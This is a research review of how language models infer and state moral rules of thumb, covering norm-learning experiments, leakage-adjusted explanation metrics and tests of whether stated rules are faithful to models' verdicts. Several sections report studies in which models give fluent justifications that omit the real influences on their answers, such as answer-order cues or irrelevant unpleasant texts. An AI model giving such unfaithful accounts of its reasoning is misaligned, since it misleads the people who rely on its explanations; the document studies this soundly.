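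The written rules also contained irrelevant material. In some tests, individual members of the community had habits that the others didn't enforce. In one case, the actual norm was to include a lightning symbol, and the model's rule mentioned it but also required a star and the words "side" and "velmish". In another, the norm was to include a star, and the model's rule mentioned only "velmish". Moral Stories has a similar problem, since several norms can explain the difference between two actions. But in this experiment the models could have used the refusals to find out which behavior mattered.

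Wynn and colleagues then made copying pointless habits a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and giving community members long-winded habits, such as starting with a sonnet. Young children copy pointless actions less often when copying puts them at a disadvantage, but the models kept copying. Accuracy and success with norms both fell by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, which had done best before.

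These norms have no moral content, so the results probably underestimate how well models would do with rules of thumb. A model can use what it learned in pretraining to infer that punching is harmful without seeing how anyone reacts, but pretraining gives it no reason to write "plok". Pretraining made a similar difference in Social Chemistry, where the network without it wrote irrelevant rules. Models did poorly on the invented norms because they had to infer the rules from observation alone. Stronger models may do better, since Gemma 4 31B averaged 69 percent across all methods and the other two models averaged about 35 percent.

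### Norms learned from experience

Real cultural norms lie between these extremes, because a model may know some of them and not others. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) had small models pursue a goal in conversation with a character from China, France, Japan, New Zealand or Saudi Arabia. The character was not supposed to reveal certain norms, and would grant the goal only if the model respected them. After each conversation, a judge scored the model's conduct as −1, 0 or 1. The model then wrote down the norms it had inferred, such as "Always present business cards with both hands", and received them in later conversations.

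The generated norms were much closer in meaning to the real ones than randomly paired norms from the same culture were. They also improved the models' behavior, but less in unfamiliar scenarios.

| Model | Gain in repeated scenarios | Gain in new scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Gemma kept a little over half of its gain in new scenarios, and Qwen kept a third. In repeated scenarios, a model could succeed by writing a note about that exact conversation, so the results for new scenarios, in the right-hand column, better measure whether it had written a general rule. The new scenarios still came from the same culture and collections of norms. Qwen's rules brought no improvement in the new Saudi scenarios.

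Writing a good norm and acting on it were also separate abilities. Within the Gemma and Qwen families, larger models generally behaved better than smaller ones, even though they inferred norms of about the same quality.

Liu, Reichart and Korhonen also rewrote some norms to contradict ordinary expectations. "Pay respect to seniors in all situations" became a norm about respecting children, and the character had no stated culture. When Gemma used norms it had written itself, its score rose from −0.42 to −0.03. This gain was larger than the one it made with real norms, perhaps because it started so much lower, but Gemma still violated the norms about as often as it followed them. The test had only 15 scenarios, so changing about three of them from a violation to full compliance would produce the whole gain.

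## Do generated rules explain a verdict or restate it?

"It is rude to run a blender at 5am" is the standard example of a rule of thumb, but it is a poor explanation. If someone is running a blender at 5am, the rule only restates the situation and adds a judgment. The word "rude" does classify the offence as bad manners rather than a crime, but the rule leaves out the reason it is rude, which is that the noise could wake people in the next room.

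Every rule of thumb contains an action and a judgment, so a generator can always produce a well-formed rule that restates the verdict, by paraphrasing the situation as the action and using the verdict as the judgment. *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models* describes rules of thumb as situated explanations, but its first example is close to a pure restatement. The situation is the advice "Brush your teeth with laundry detergent", and the rule is "It is harmful to brush teeth with laundry detergent". Only the word "harmful" adds an explanation. If the rule said "wrong" instead, a reader would learn nothing beyond the verdict.

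People also give verdicts instead of reasons. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) analysed 2,744 comments that people wrote after judging moral dilemmas, and counted a comment as no explanation if it stated a position without a substantive reason. The tool that sorted the comments by type of reasoning reached an F1 score of only 0.69 against expert labels, so people still need to check software that does this sorting.

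### Repetition, emptiness and idleness

A rule can fail to explain a verdict in at least three ways, one of which is to repeat the case. For example, the lecture slides on Social Chemistry include the situation "Tattooing my boyfriend while he was sleeping". The rule "It is wrong to tattoo your boyfriend while he is sleeping" restates that situation without explaining why the tattoo was wrong.

"It is bad to do bad things" has the opposite problem. It applies to every wrong act, but nobody could use it to find out whether an act is wrong, because they would have to know that already to apply it. Molière made fun of this kind of explanation with a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which means a power to cause sleep.

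An idle norm is harder to spot because it is true, fits the case and has real content. Suppose the needle was dirty. "You should always use a clean needle for a tattoo" is good advice that the person with the needle ignored, but a clean needle would not have made the tattoo acceptable. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon used a similar example against the view that explaining an event means deducing it from a general law. A man takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, but the pills made no difference.

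A reader can tell whether a rule repeats the situation by comparing the two, and whether it is empty by reading the rule alone. Finding out whether a rule is idle, meaning it has no effect on the verdict, requires changing a detail of the case, such as whether the needle is clean, and checking whether the verdict changes too.

A prompt can block the most obvious repetition. *OMIT the Action* (2026), which studies how the framing of a dilemma affects models' answers, includes a prompt that tells the model to state its moral position as a one-sentence principle before it answers. The principle may not contain "yes", "no" or the action verb from the question. A model could still get around this by writing "inking" for "tattooing", and the ban doesn't prevent empty or idle principles.

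### A test by new cases

In all three failures, the rule doesn't help with the next case. This suggests a test. A rule explains a verdict to the extent that it names a feature of the act and leads anyone who applies it to other cases to the correct verdicts.

The contrast test for Moral Stories is weaker, because it only requires a norm to favor one of two given actions. "It's rude to order Linda to the printer" passes that test even though it repeats one of the actions.

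Here are three candidate rules for the tattoo. The first is invented, a model generated the second, and a person wrote the third.

- **Repeating:** It is wrong to tattoo your boyfriend while he is sleeping.
- **Generic:** It's wrong to do something that could hurt your significant other.
- **Human:** You should never put a permanent mark on someone without their consent.

Suppose a reader judges acts by one rule alone, calling an act wrong if the rule covers it and acceptable if not. The table compares the reader's verdicts with those most people would presumably give.

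| New case | Verdict | Repeating | Generic | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tattooing a stranger who has passed out | wrong | miss | miss | hit |
| Tattooing my boyfriend while he tells me to stop | wrong | miss | hit | hit |
| Tattooing my boyfriend with a design he chose | acceptable | hit | miss | hit |
| Tattooing a friend who asked me to | acceptable | hit | hit | hit |
| Cutting off my boyfriend's hair while he was sleeping | wrong | miss | hit | miss |
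| Total | | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The repeating rule covers none of the new cases. It gets two verdicts right only because two of the acts are acceptable, and calling every act acceptable would do equally well. The generic rule does no better than calling every act wrong. It gives the wrong verdict on the third case because a tattoo hurts even when the boyfriend wants one.

Only the human rule does better than giving the same verdict every time, and it does so because it mentions consent. It gets the haircut case wrong because hair grows back. The rule "You shouldn't change someone's body without their consent" would get all five cases right.

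Five cases are far too few for a real comparison, and the choice of cases matters. If we added a surgeon who leaves a scar while saving an unconscious crash victim, the two rules would tie at four out of six, because the human rule as written forbids this and the generic rule doesn't. Anyone who runs this test therefore needs to fix a method for choosing cases before seeing the rules. The cases should stay close to the original, and people should agree on their verdicts, because the verdict on a case like piercing a baby's ears would depend mostly on who was judging.

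### What repetitive wording shows

No one has published a count of how many generated rules are repeating, empty or idle. The nearest evidence is the diversity measure in Moral Stories, on which T5's norms fell short of the human score of 0.56. In the paper's appendix, GPT-2 and BART also fell short, scoring between 0.45 and 0.47 whatever parts of the story they received. Emelin and colleagues conclude that models tend to generate generic norms rather than highly specific ones.

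That reading is reasonable, but the measure is only the share of one- to four-word sequences that are distinct. The norms "It's wrong to steal" and "It's wrong to lie" contain 20 such sequences, counting "It's" as one word, and 14 are distinct, for a score of 0.70. Only their opening is generic. Stock openings like this one could account for some of the gap between T5 and people.

The choice of test stories may contribute too. Emelin and colleagues reserved the most isolated norms for testing, so a model trained on more ordinary norms would tend to produce ordinary wording. But all of these models used nucleus sampling, which adds variety. Beam search, which gave the best-rated rules in the Moral Integrity Corpus, would probably have made the generated rules even less diverse.

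Measuring diversity also doesn't show whether a rule merely restates the action it should explain, and restatement can even raise the score. A generator that paraphrased the divergent action in every story would use different words each time, because every story is different. It could easily beat the human diversity score without explaining anything. High diversity is therefore no evidence that the rules are good, although low diversity does suggest that they are generic.

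### Measuring what an explanation adds

Researchers who study written explanations of other kinds of answers call the problem of repetition "label leakage", meaning that an explanation gives away the answer it is supposed to support. Three measures are meant to separate leakage from new information.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, start from the idea that a good explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer. Their observer, called a simulator, is another language model. It predicts the answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking. The gain for each example is 1, 0 or −1:

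gain = (correct with input and explanation) − (correct with input alone)

The score, LAS, averages the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then takes the midpoint:

LAS = ½ × (mean gain if leaking + mean gain if not leaking)

Suppose a model gives 100 moral verdicts, each with a rule, and 80 of the rules leak the verdict. For those 80 cases, the simulator predicts 60 verdicts correctly from the situation alone and all 80 when also given the rule. For the other 20, it predicts 12 correctly from the situation alone and 11 when also given the rule.

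leaking: (80 − 60) / 80 = 0.25

not leaking: (11 − 12) / 20 = −0.05

LAS = ½ × (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.10

Without the adjustment, the gain would be (91 − 72) / 100 = 0.19. The adjustment removes nearly half of this apparent gain, because the rules that don't give away the verdict are slightly worse than no rule at all.

An explanation can leak the answer and still be good. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak about 85 percent of the time for a set of commonsense questions and 97 percent for a set of inferences between sentences. In one example, the question is what marathon runners might be prone to after pushing themselves too hard. The generated explanation, that running too hard is likely to leave you exhausted, reveals the answer "exhaustion" but also helps the simulator.

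More worryingly, when crowd workers scored the quality of explanations, the best predictor of a high score was whether the explanation leaked the answer. The scores had no clear relationship with the gain. If the same is true of moral rules, generators get some of their high relevance ratings for restating the verdict.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, deal with leakage by comparing each explanation with a deliberately useless one. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", the useless version is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." This is very close to a rule that repeats its case. Write b for the useless version, r for the real explanation and y for the answer. One evaluation model sees only b, and another sees both:

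REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

A score near zero means the explanation adds almost nothing to the restatement. In the set of inferences between sentences, where many explanations follow a template such as "A implies B", human explanations scored 0.08 and generated ones less than 0.01. Human explanations for one set of commonsense questions scored 0.79.

REV works less well when there are only two or three possible answers, as is usual with moral verdicts. The sentence "Tattooing your boyfriend while he is sleeping is wrong" already contains the verdict. If the first evaluation model gives that verdict a probability of 0.99 after reading the sentence, the highest score any rule can get is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, so an excellent rule would score almost the same as a useless one.

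In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) try to remove the leak instead. A very small model first learns to guess the answer from the explanation alone, which exposes the words that give it away. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. The evaluation model then trains on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to ignore their differences. The score is how much the explanation still improves the prediction over the question alone.

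The researchers compared the measures on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. For that question, the useful explanation lists relevant facts, including that people can ride horses. Scores can be compared only within a column.

| Explanation | LAS | REV | RORA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts plus the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
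| The answer alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |
| The question restated with its answer | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |

Only RORA scores the facts clearly higher than the restatements, and adding the answer to the facts barely changes their score. LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks the answer, because there is no non-leaking group to average. REV gives its highest score to the bare answer. On multiple-choice questions, where the options change each time, REV ranked the explanations much as RORA did, which supports the view that REV's problem comes from having a small, fixed set of answers.

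### Why moral rules are harder to score

These papers tested their measures on commonsense questions and inferences between sentences. Nobody seems to have applied LAS, REV or RORA to moral rules of thumb, and doing so would require more than changing the dataset.

A rule's judgment often reveals the verdict, so LAS could easily be undefined for a whole corpus. One remedy is to delete the judgment and keep the action, which is easy with Social Chemistry because Forbes and colleagues had workers copy the action separately. The simulator would then receive "injuring a person" instead of "It is unacceptable to injure a person".

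But "injuring" also points strongly to the verdict "wrong", which is appropriate here because the injury is the reason for the verdict. Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "betray" and "steal" thick terms because they both describe and evaluate an act. "Harmful" in the toothbrushing rule is another example. RORA's small model would probably flag thick terms as leaks, and the evaluation model would be trained to ignore them. The measure could then discount the reason along with the verdict.

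The problem is smaller in the Moral Integrity Corpus, where a rule may count for or against the chatbot's reply. For example, the rule "It is bad to use harmful substances" doesn't reveal whether the chatbot used any. A simulator also needs the conversation to predict the verdict, so fewer rules should reveal the verdict on their own.

Jiang and colleagues' human ratings would be simpler to copy. Raters first decided whether an explanation supported the answer and, if it did, rated how much new information it added beyond restating the question and the answer. On a scale from −1 to 3, GPT-4's explanations averaged 2.69 and those of Flan-T5, a much smaller model, averaged 0.39. None of the ratings for the three moral corpora directly measures how much new information a rule adds, and rating a few hundred rules would be enough for a first estimate.

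### Predicting verdicts on new dilemmas

Another way to avoid leakage is to test the explanation only on cases other than the one it explains. This is the test from the tattoo example, except that it predicts the model's own verdicts instead of most people's. Two studies have run this test on moral dilemmas, though with free-form explanations rather than rules of thumb.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) contains templates for yes-or-no questions on twelve topics, including moral dilemmas and the kind of conflict people describe on r/AmItheAsshole. Each template has five blanks, and the test questions fill some of them with phrases that never occur in the training questions. GPT-4 predicted another model's answers to the test questions from ten similar questions with that model's answers and explanations. None of these explanations was for the question being predicted, so an explanation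 that only restated its verdict could not help.

The table shows the prediction error for two small models that explained their answers step by step. Lower is better.

| Topic | Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r/AmItheAsshole conflicts | Flan-Alpaca, 3 billion weights | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| r/AmItheAsshole conflicts | Vicuna, 7 billion weights | 0.09 | 0.07 |
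| Moral dilemmas | Flan-Alpaca, 3 billion weights | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Moral dilemmas | Vicuna, 7 billion weights | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The explanations helped slightly with the everyday conflicts, but with the dilemmas they either made no difference or made results worse. Averaged over all twelve topics, no kind of explanation in the study did better than no explanation. These models are very weak by current standards, so the result may not apply to newer ones.

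Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, repeated the idea with 18 stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a similar question, and guesses the model's answer to the second question with and without the explanation. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

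NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictor's accuracy from 72.5 to 82.05 percent, about 35 percent of the possible improvement (9.55 of 27.5 points). The predictor knows the original answer with or without the explanation, so an explanation that only restates that answer should not raise accuracy.

In the tattoo example, a reader who knows only that the tattoo was wrong might guess "wrong" for all five new cases and get three right. The human rule raises that to four right, for a score of (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.5. The generic rule scores 0, and the repeating rule scores −0.5 if applied mechanically, though a sensible reader would ignore it.

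Mayne and colleagues also choose the new cases by a fixed method, taking them from existing data and allowing at most two features to differ from the original. By this standard, the surgeon case would be too different from the tattoo case to count, since the people, the act and its purpose are not the same.

Explanations helped overall for every model, but they helped least with moral questions. The score averaged 6.0 percent on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, compared with 42.8 percent on predicting diabetes. For all four Gemma 3 models, explanations of the dilemmas made predictions worse. The researchers warn against reading much into differences between datasets, which vary in difficulty and in other ways. Still, six of the 18 models gave moral explanations that misled the predictors more than they helped, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

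A rule can have real content, rather than repeat the case, and still fail to predict what a model will choose in a similar case. In one dilemma, four men would die if the car continued straight, and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so anyone who had relied on the principle would have predicted the wrong choice. Whether the principle played any part in the first choice is a separate question.

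Training models to explain themselves has not solved this. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested such training on odd behavior and mistakes in ordinary conversations, not specifically on moral judgments. The trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific and often false claims about what would change the model's behavior. So a more specific rule is not necessarily a better explanation, even though it is easier to test.

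### When a plain norm is enough

A defender of short rules could object that this asks too much of them. A rule of thumb is useful because it is general. A parent who tells a child that it's not OK to hurt people doesn't add exceptions for surgeons and boxers, but the child still learns something.

The objection is right about exceptions. The moral philosopher W. D. Ross held that principles such as "keep your promises" describe considerations that always count but can be outweighed by others. On this view, "It is unacceptable to injure a person" can partly explain why a punch is wrong, even though it gives the wrong verdict on surgery. A fairer test would compare pairs of cases that differ only in the feature the rule describes, and check whether the act with that feature seems worse. Punching a friend is worse than shouting at him, other things being equal, so the rule passes this test.

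Jonathan Dancy, a critic of moral principles, denies that even this always holds. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. If he is right, no short rule will pass every pair, and researchers can measure only how often a rule passes among ordinary cases. That measure would still separate the rule about consent from the one about hurting a partner, because the second doesn't help distinguish a wanted tattoo from an unwanted one.

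How much a rule explains also depends on who reads it. REV reflects this because its score depends on what the evaluation model can already infer. "It is harmful to brush teeth with laundry detergent" is nearly uninformative for an adult but possibly quite useful for a four-year-old. Forbes and colleagues had their workers write as if for a five-year-old, so some rules that look like restatements may suit their intended reader.

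Some explanations also have to end in a norm. If someone wonders why it is rude not to shake hands after losing a game, there may be little to say except that people expect it. In the artificial communities that Wynn and colleagues built, a rule such as starting every message with "gramblix" was the whole reason the other models refused to answer. Even so, a norm has to apply beyond the case it explains. If a chess player stormed off after losing on Tuesday, "It's rude to storm off after losing at chess on a Tuesday" only restates the verdict that this was rude. "It's rude not to shake hands after losing a game" explains the verdict, because it applies equally to a tennis player on Friday.

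## Does the stated rule reflect what produced the model's verdict?

A model might call a tennis player rude and give the rule "It's rude not to shake hands after losing a game." The rule can explain why the player was rude even if the model's verdict depended on something else, such as the word "stormed" in the description. A rule is convincing if readers accept it as a reason for the verdict, and faithful if it reflects what led the model to the verdict. Readers can judge how convincing a rule is from the case, the rule and the verdict, but they can't tell from these whether it is faithful, because two models can reach the same verdict in different ways and write the same rule. Training doesn't ensure faithfulness either, because the generators learned from rules that people wrote.

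### Four ways to combine a rule and a verdict

A language model writes one word after another, so earlier text can influence later text but not the reverse. For a situation s, a verdict v and a rule r, the probability of the whole output splits in one of two ways:

verdict first: p(v | s) × p(r | s, v)

rule first: p(r | s) × p(v | s, r)

| Arrangement | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
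| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict, then rule | The text of the rule did not affect the verdict. | whether the verdict and the rule had a common cause inside the model |
| Rule, then verdict | The rule was in the input when the model chose the verdict. | whether the rule made any difference |
| Both in one answer | One model produced both from the same description. | whether either influenced the other |
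| A second model writes the rule | The rule's writer did not produce the verdict. | whether the writer guessed the first model's reason correctly |

A rule that comes after the verdict can still reflect what produced it. A model might represent internally that someone got hurt, use this to answer "wrong", and use it again to write a rule about injury. But the second factor, p(r | s, v), is defined for any verdict, so if a user replaces "wrong" with "acceptable" before the rule begins, the model can write a rule to support "acceptable".

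When the rule comes before the verdict, researchers can swap it for another and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.9 for the punch in the first section, whether the rule forbids injuring people or permits revenge. The rule then had no effect, even though it came first. Kim and colleagues tested chatbot replies this way by swapping Canary's rules for random ones, and the replies depended on the rule.

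Asking for the verdict and the rule in one answer usually amounts to one of the first two arrangements. Canary, for instance, writes its safety label before its rules. A model could also produce the verdict and the rule separately from the same internal state, so that neither text affected the other, but they could still depend on different parts of that state.

A second model has the least evidence about what produced the first model's verdict when it receives only one case and one answer. It may infer the cause more accurately from many verdicts, since these can reveal a pattern that the first model's own explanations leave out.

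### Three tests on one postcard

Suppose two models call "Reading a postcard addressed to my roommate" wrong and give the same rule, "You shouldn't read other people's mail without permission." The invented numbers below are each model's probability of answering "wrong".

| Version of the case | Verdict the rule supports | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | wrong | 0.70 | 0.70 |
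| The roommate asked me to read it to her | acceptable | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Reading a letter addressed to my neighbor | wrong | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Original, after a paragraph about a pleasant picnic | wrong | 0.69 | 0.30 |

The second row changes the feature that the rule mentions. Permission lowers the probability by 0.60 for model A but by only 0.05 for model B, so it had little effect on B's verdict.

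This test can fail a faithful rule when a verdict has several sufficient reasons. If I had also read the postcard aloud at a party to embarrass my roommate, the act might still be wrong even if she had given me permission to read it. Measuring the change in the verdict's probability helps, because removing one of two reasons may lower that probability without changing the verdict.

The third row applies the rule to a new case and compares the result with the model's own verdict. Model A's verdict fits the rule, but model B's doesn't. However, nearly everyone disapproves of reading a neighbor's letters, so a sensible rule will match many of a model's verdicts whether or not the model relies on it. To account for this, Mayne and colleagues measured how much an explanation improved predictions compared with no explanation.

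The last row adds a picnic, which shouldn't matter but changes model B's verdict to "acceptable". B might now write "It's OK to read a postcard, since anyone can see it." This is a good reason, but it doesn't mention the picnic.

A rule of thumb is almost certain to fail this test whenever an irrelevant detail affects the verdict. To be faithful, B would have to write something like "It's OK to read people's mail after a picnic", which no annotator would write. A rule of thumb has to be a general judgment that makes sense to a stranger, so it leaves out the influences this test is meant to detect, whereas a free-form explanation could mention them.

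### Reasons that people find afterwards

People also give reasons that had little to do with how they reached their judgments. In 2001 Jonathan Haidt, one of the psychologists behind moral foundations theory, argued that people usually judge by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of birth control, keep it secret and feel closer as a result. Many people immediately call this wrong and cite birth defects or emotional harm, although the story rules out both. When an interviewer points this out, they often keep their verdict and admit they can't explain it.

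This resembles the test with the roommate's permission, because the verdict stays the same even though the feature people mention is absent. Critics have objected that many people don't believe that nobody was harmed, so harm may have been their real reason. Edited cases for models have the same weakness, since a model can still infer a feature that was removed from the text.

Haidt's theory shows that a fluent, sincere and widely accepted reason can be unfaithful, so a model's rule isn't faithful just because it resembles what a person would say. But the theory gives no reason to expect that models work like people.

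### Influences that the reasons leave out

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested written reasoning in general by adding irrelevant cues to prompts. In one experiment, they arranged the prompt's examples so that the correct answer was always option A. Models then picked A more often and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar omissions in two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) cite both studies as reasons to doubt that a fluent moral justification has any causal connection to the answer.

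*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment for moral verdicts. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but had no bearing on the cases. One unpleasant text describes a drunk man with a strong smell who grabs the reader's sleeve at a train station. The table shows how likely four models were to call an everyday act wrong after such a text, averaged over 500 acts.

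| Model | No added text | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.3% | 33.8% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2% | 47.5% | 51.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.2% | 34.6% | 43.1% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 47.4% | 61.2% | 86.5% |

After an unpleasant text, Gemma called nearly every act wrong. Even GPT-4.1, by far the strongest of the four models, became 31 points more likely to call an act wrong. This part of the study recorded only the models' verdicts.

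In clear-cut choices between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run, GPT-4.1's probability of choosing the moral action fell only from 100 to 98.6 percent. Llama's fell from 96 to 66 percent after unpleasant texts, but it also fell to 75 percent after neutral ones, so most of the drop came from adding any text. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

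Shaw and colleagues also studied the reasons models state, using 250 conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole. The models gave a verdict first and then an explanation of up to a paragraph. After Qwen was given unpleasant texts, its probability of blaming the person who wrote the post fell from 55 to 37 percent. A separate classifier scored the explanations for the five moral foundations, and these scores typically changed by less than 2 percent for every model. So the verdicts could change substantially while the explanations kept appealing to the same kinds of concern.

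Unfaithful explanations would produce this result, but the measure is coarse. An explanation that blames a person for unfairness and one that defends the same person as fair would both score high on fairness. The scores also don't show whether any explanation mentioned the distractor.

Sometimes the influence of an earlier text does appear in a model's reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Qwen connected one case to an earlier text about an untidy roommate and wrote "so maybe the user is in a bad mood". It then treated the question of what to do as one about what someone in that mood would probably do. This reasoning may well reflect what produced its choice, but it is a bad reason for a moral choice. In a small test on clear-cut cases, unpleasant texts moved Qwen's choices by about 5 points with or without step-by-step reasoning.

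*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that explicit deliberation made verdicts only slightly more stable. It searched three models' reasoning on 1,200 scenarios for passages where a model checked its conclusion against the facts or reconsidered its first answer. A model can write such careful-looking passages without changing how it reaches a verdict.

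Some newer models are unaffected by at least some irrelevant features. *Value Entanglement* (2026) tested whether models confuse moral goodness with other kinds of goodness, such as good grammar or economic value. One set of 68 items combined three levels of morality with four levels of grammar. The F statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and chance alone gives a value of about 1. For GPT-5.4's moral ratings, F was 1,351 for the moral level and 0.13 for grammar. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a similar result, and economic value had no detectable effect on either model's moral ratings. However, the models gave these ratings without reasons, and bad grammar may be easier to disregard than a disgusting scene.

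### When the context should matter

A change of context can also be morally relevant, and a faithful rule should then include it. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took 302 dilemmas in which one action breaks a moral rule, such as the rule against killing, and wrote up to three variations of each. One made the benefits of breaking the rule explicit, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced a stranger with a relative or someone else close.

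Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A model's caution in the original dilemmas didn't predict how much it shifted. On average, the models responded most to explicit benefits. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the scenarios responded most to close relationships (12.2 points), then to suffering (10.5) and benefits (8.3).

Sauter and Schirmer recorded only the models' choices, with reasoning features switched off, so they didn't test stated reasons. But their design would suit such a test. Suppose a model refuses to smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger, agrees to do it for the user's child, and gives the rule "It's okay to break the law to save a life." A life was at stake both times, so the rule leaves out the family tie that made the difference, though most readers would still find the rule convincing.

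### Principles that don't match choices

Another approach is to ask a model for its principles and its verdicts separately and compare them. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024) did this with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, using one questionnaire about which concerns matter in moral judgments generally and another about concrete acts. In most cases, the models' stated values accounted for less than 8 percent of the variation in their concrete judgments, compared with 17 to 38 percent for people.

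The paper calls this gap moral hypocrisy, but the statistic depends on how much the answers vary. People differ in their values, and these differences can predict their judgments. If one model's answers differ mostly at random across repeated runs, differences in its stated values will predict little about its judgments, even if the two fit together well. The models were also told not to explain their answers, so the study compared the values they endorsed with their verdicts and didn't test the reasons for particular verdicts.

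Kasat and colleagues compared the justifications and choices of 13 newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. They posed six classic dilemmas in three ways and collected more than 600 responses. A model judge then sorted the responses by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to universal principles. The judge put 86 percent of the responses in the top two stages, which account for about 20 percent of typical human reasoning.

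The stage of a model's justification was strongly associated with its choice of action (Cramér's V = 0.61, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). The match was best for large models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1, and worst for mid-sized models such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, which gave higher-stage justifications for choices that fitted lower stages.

This is limited evidence about faithfulness for two reasons. First, Kohlberg scored people's reasons rather than their choices, because someone at any stage can defend either stealing a drug for a dying spouse or refusing to steal it. Calling a choice "low-stage" is therefore questionable. Second, and more importantly, a model can rationalize by settling on an action and then writing a justification to suit it. A match between the two is therefore hardly evidence of faithfulness, though a mismatch is evidence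 against it.

Stated reasons can also conflict with one another. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) told three small models to answer from a single ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. Each model answered three versions of a question about the same scenario. The researchers used a Gemini model and human annotators to turn the answers into logical statements, then checked each pair for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost zero to 78 percent, depending on the theory and the scenario.

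Three answers make three pairs, so the contradiction rate reaches 67 percent if one answer contradicts the other two. The versions also differed slightly in the moral conflict they raised, so some apparent contradictions may be sensible answers to different questions. Still, a model whose principles change this easily can't be applying one fixed principle, even if it states one.

### SaGE and the consistency of rules

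In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) used rules of thumb to measure this sort of consistency. They took 10,000 questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus, had a Vicuna model write five paraphrases of each, and collected answers from 11 models. They then used a few-shot prompt to generate a rule for every question and answer. If a model answers consistently, its five rules for a question should mean nearly the same thing.

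SaGE compares numerical representations of the rules. Each rule's share p is its total similarity to the other rules, divided by the sum of these totals for all five. The score combines the average similarity of all pairs with the entropy of the shares, which is highest when no rule stands out:

score = average similarity × (−Σ p log p) / log 5

Suppose four of five rules have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and the fifth has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The average similarity is 0.62, the entropy term is 0.95, and the score is about 0.59. The entropy term changes little even with an outlier, so SaGE mostly measures average similarity.

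The formula in the paper subtracts this product from 1, which would give five identical rules a score of 0. But Bonagiri and colleagues treat higher scores as a sign of greater consistency, and their scores rise with other measures of similarity, so the reported numbers are probably the product itself.

GPT-3.5 gave the most consistent answers, with a score of 0.681, and GPT-4 scored 0.641. When the researchers scored the rules instead, the scores fell to 0.478 and 0.438. A likely reason is that the rule writer added inconsistency of its own, a risk that Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge. However, scores based on rules agreed slightly better with people's judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.56 for scores based on answers).

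The paper describes the rules as ones the models "followed", but its method can't establish that. The rules came from a separate step that used only the question and the answer. In one example in the prompt, the question is when it is worth fighting a losing battle, the answer is never, and the rule is "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win." The answer doesn't mention cowardice, so the rule's writer must have added it. SaGE therefore measures whether answers stay similar when a question is reworded, and a model could get a perfect score with rules that played no part in producing its answers.

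The researchers also put a human-written rule into GPT-3.5's prompt before it answered, and they report that SaGE rose from 0.438 to 0.548. The starting figure may be a mistake, because 0.438 is GPT-4's score in the main results, while the other three scores listed with it match GPT-3.5's. If the correct figure is GPT-3.5's own 0.478, the gain is 0.07 instead of 0.11. Either way, the result suggests that a rule stated beforehand can influence an answer.

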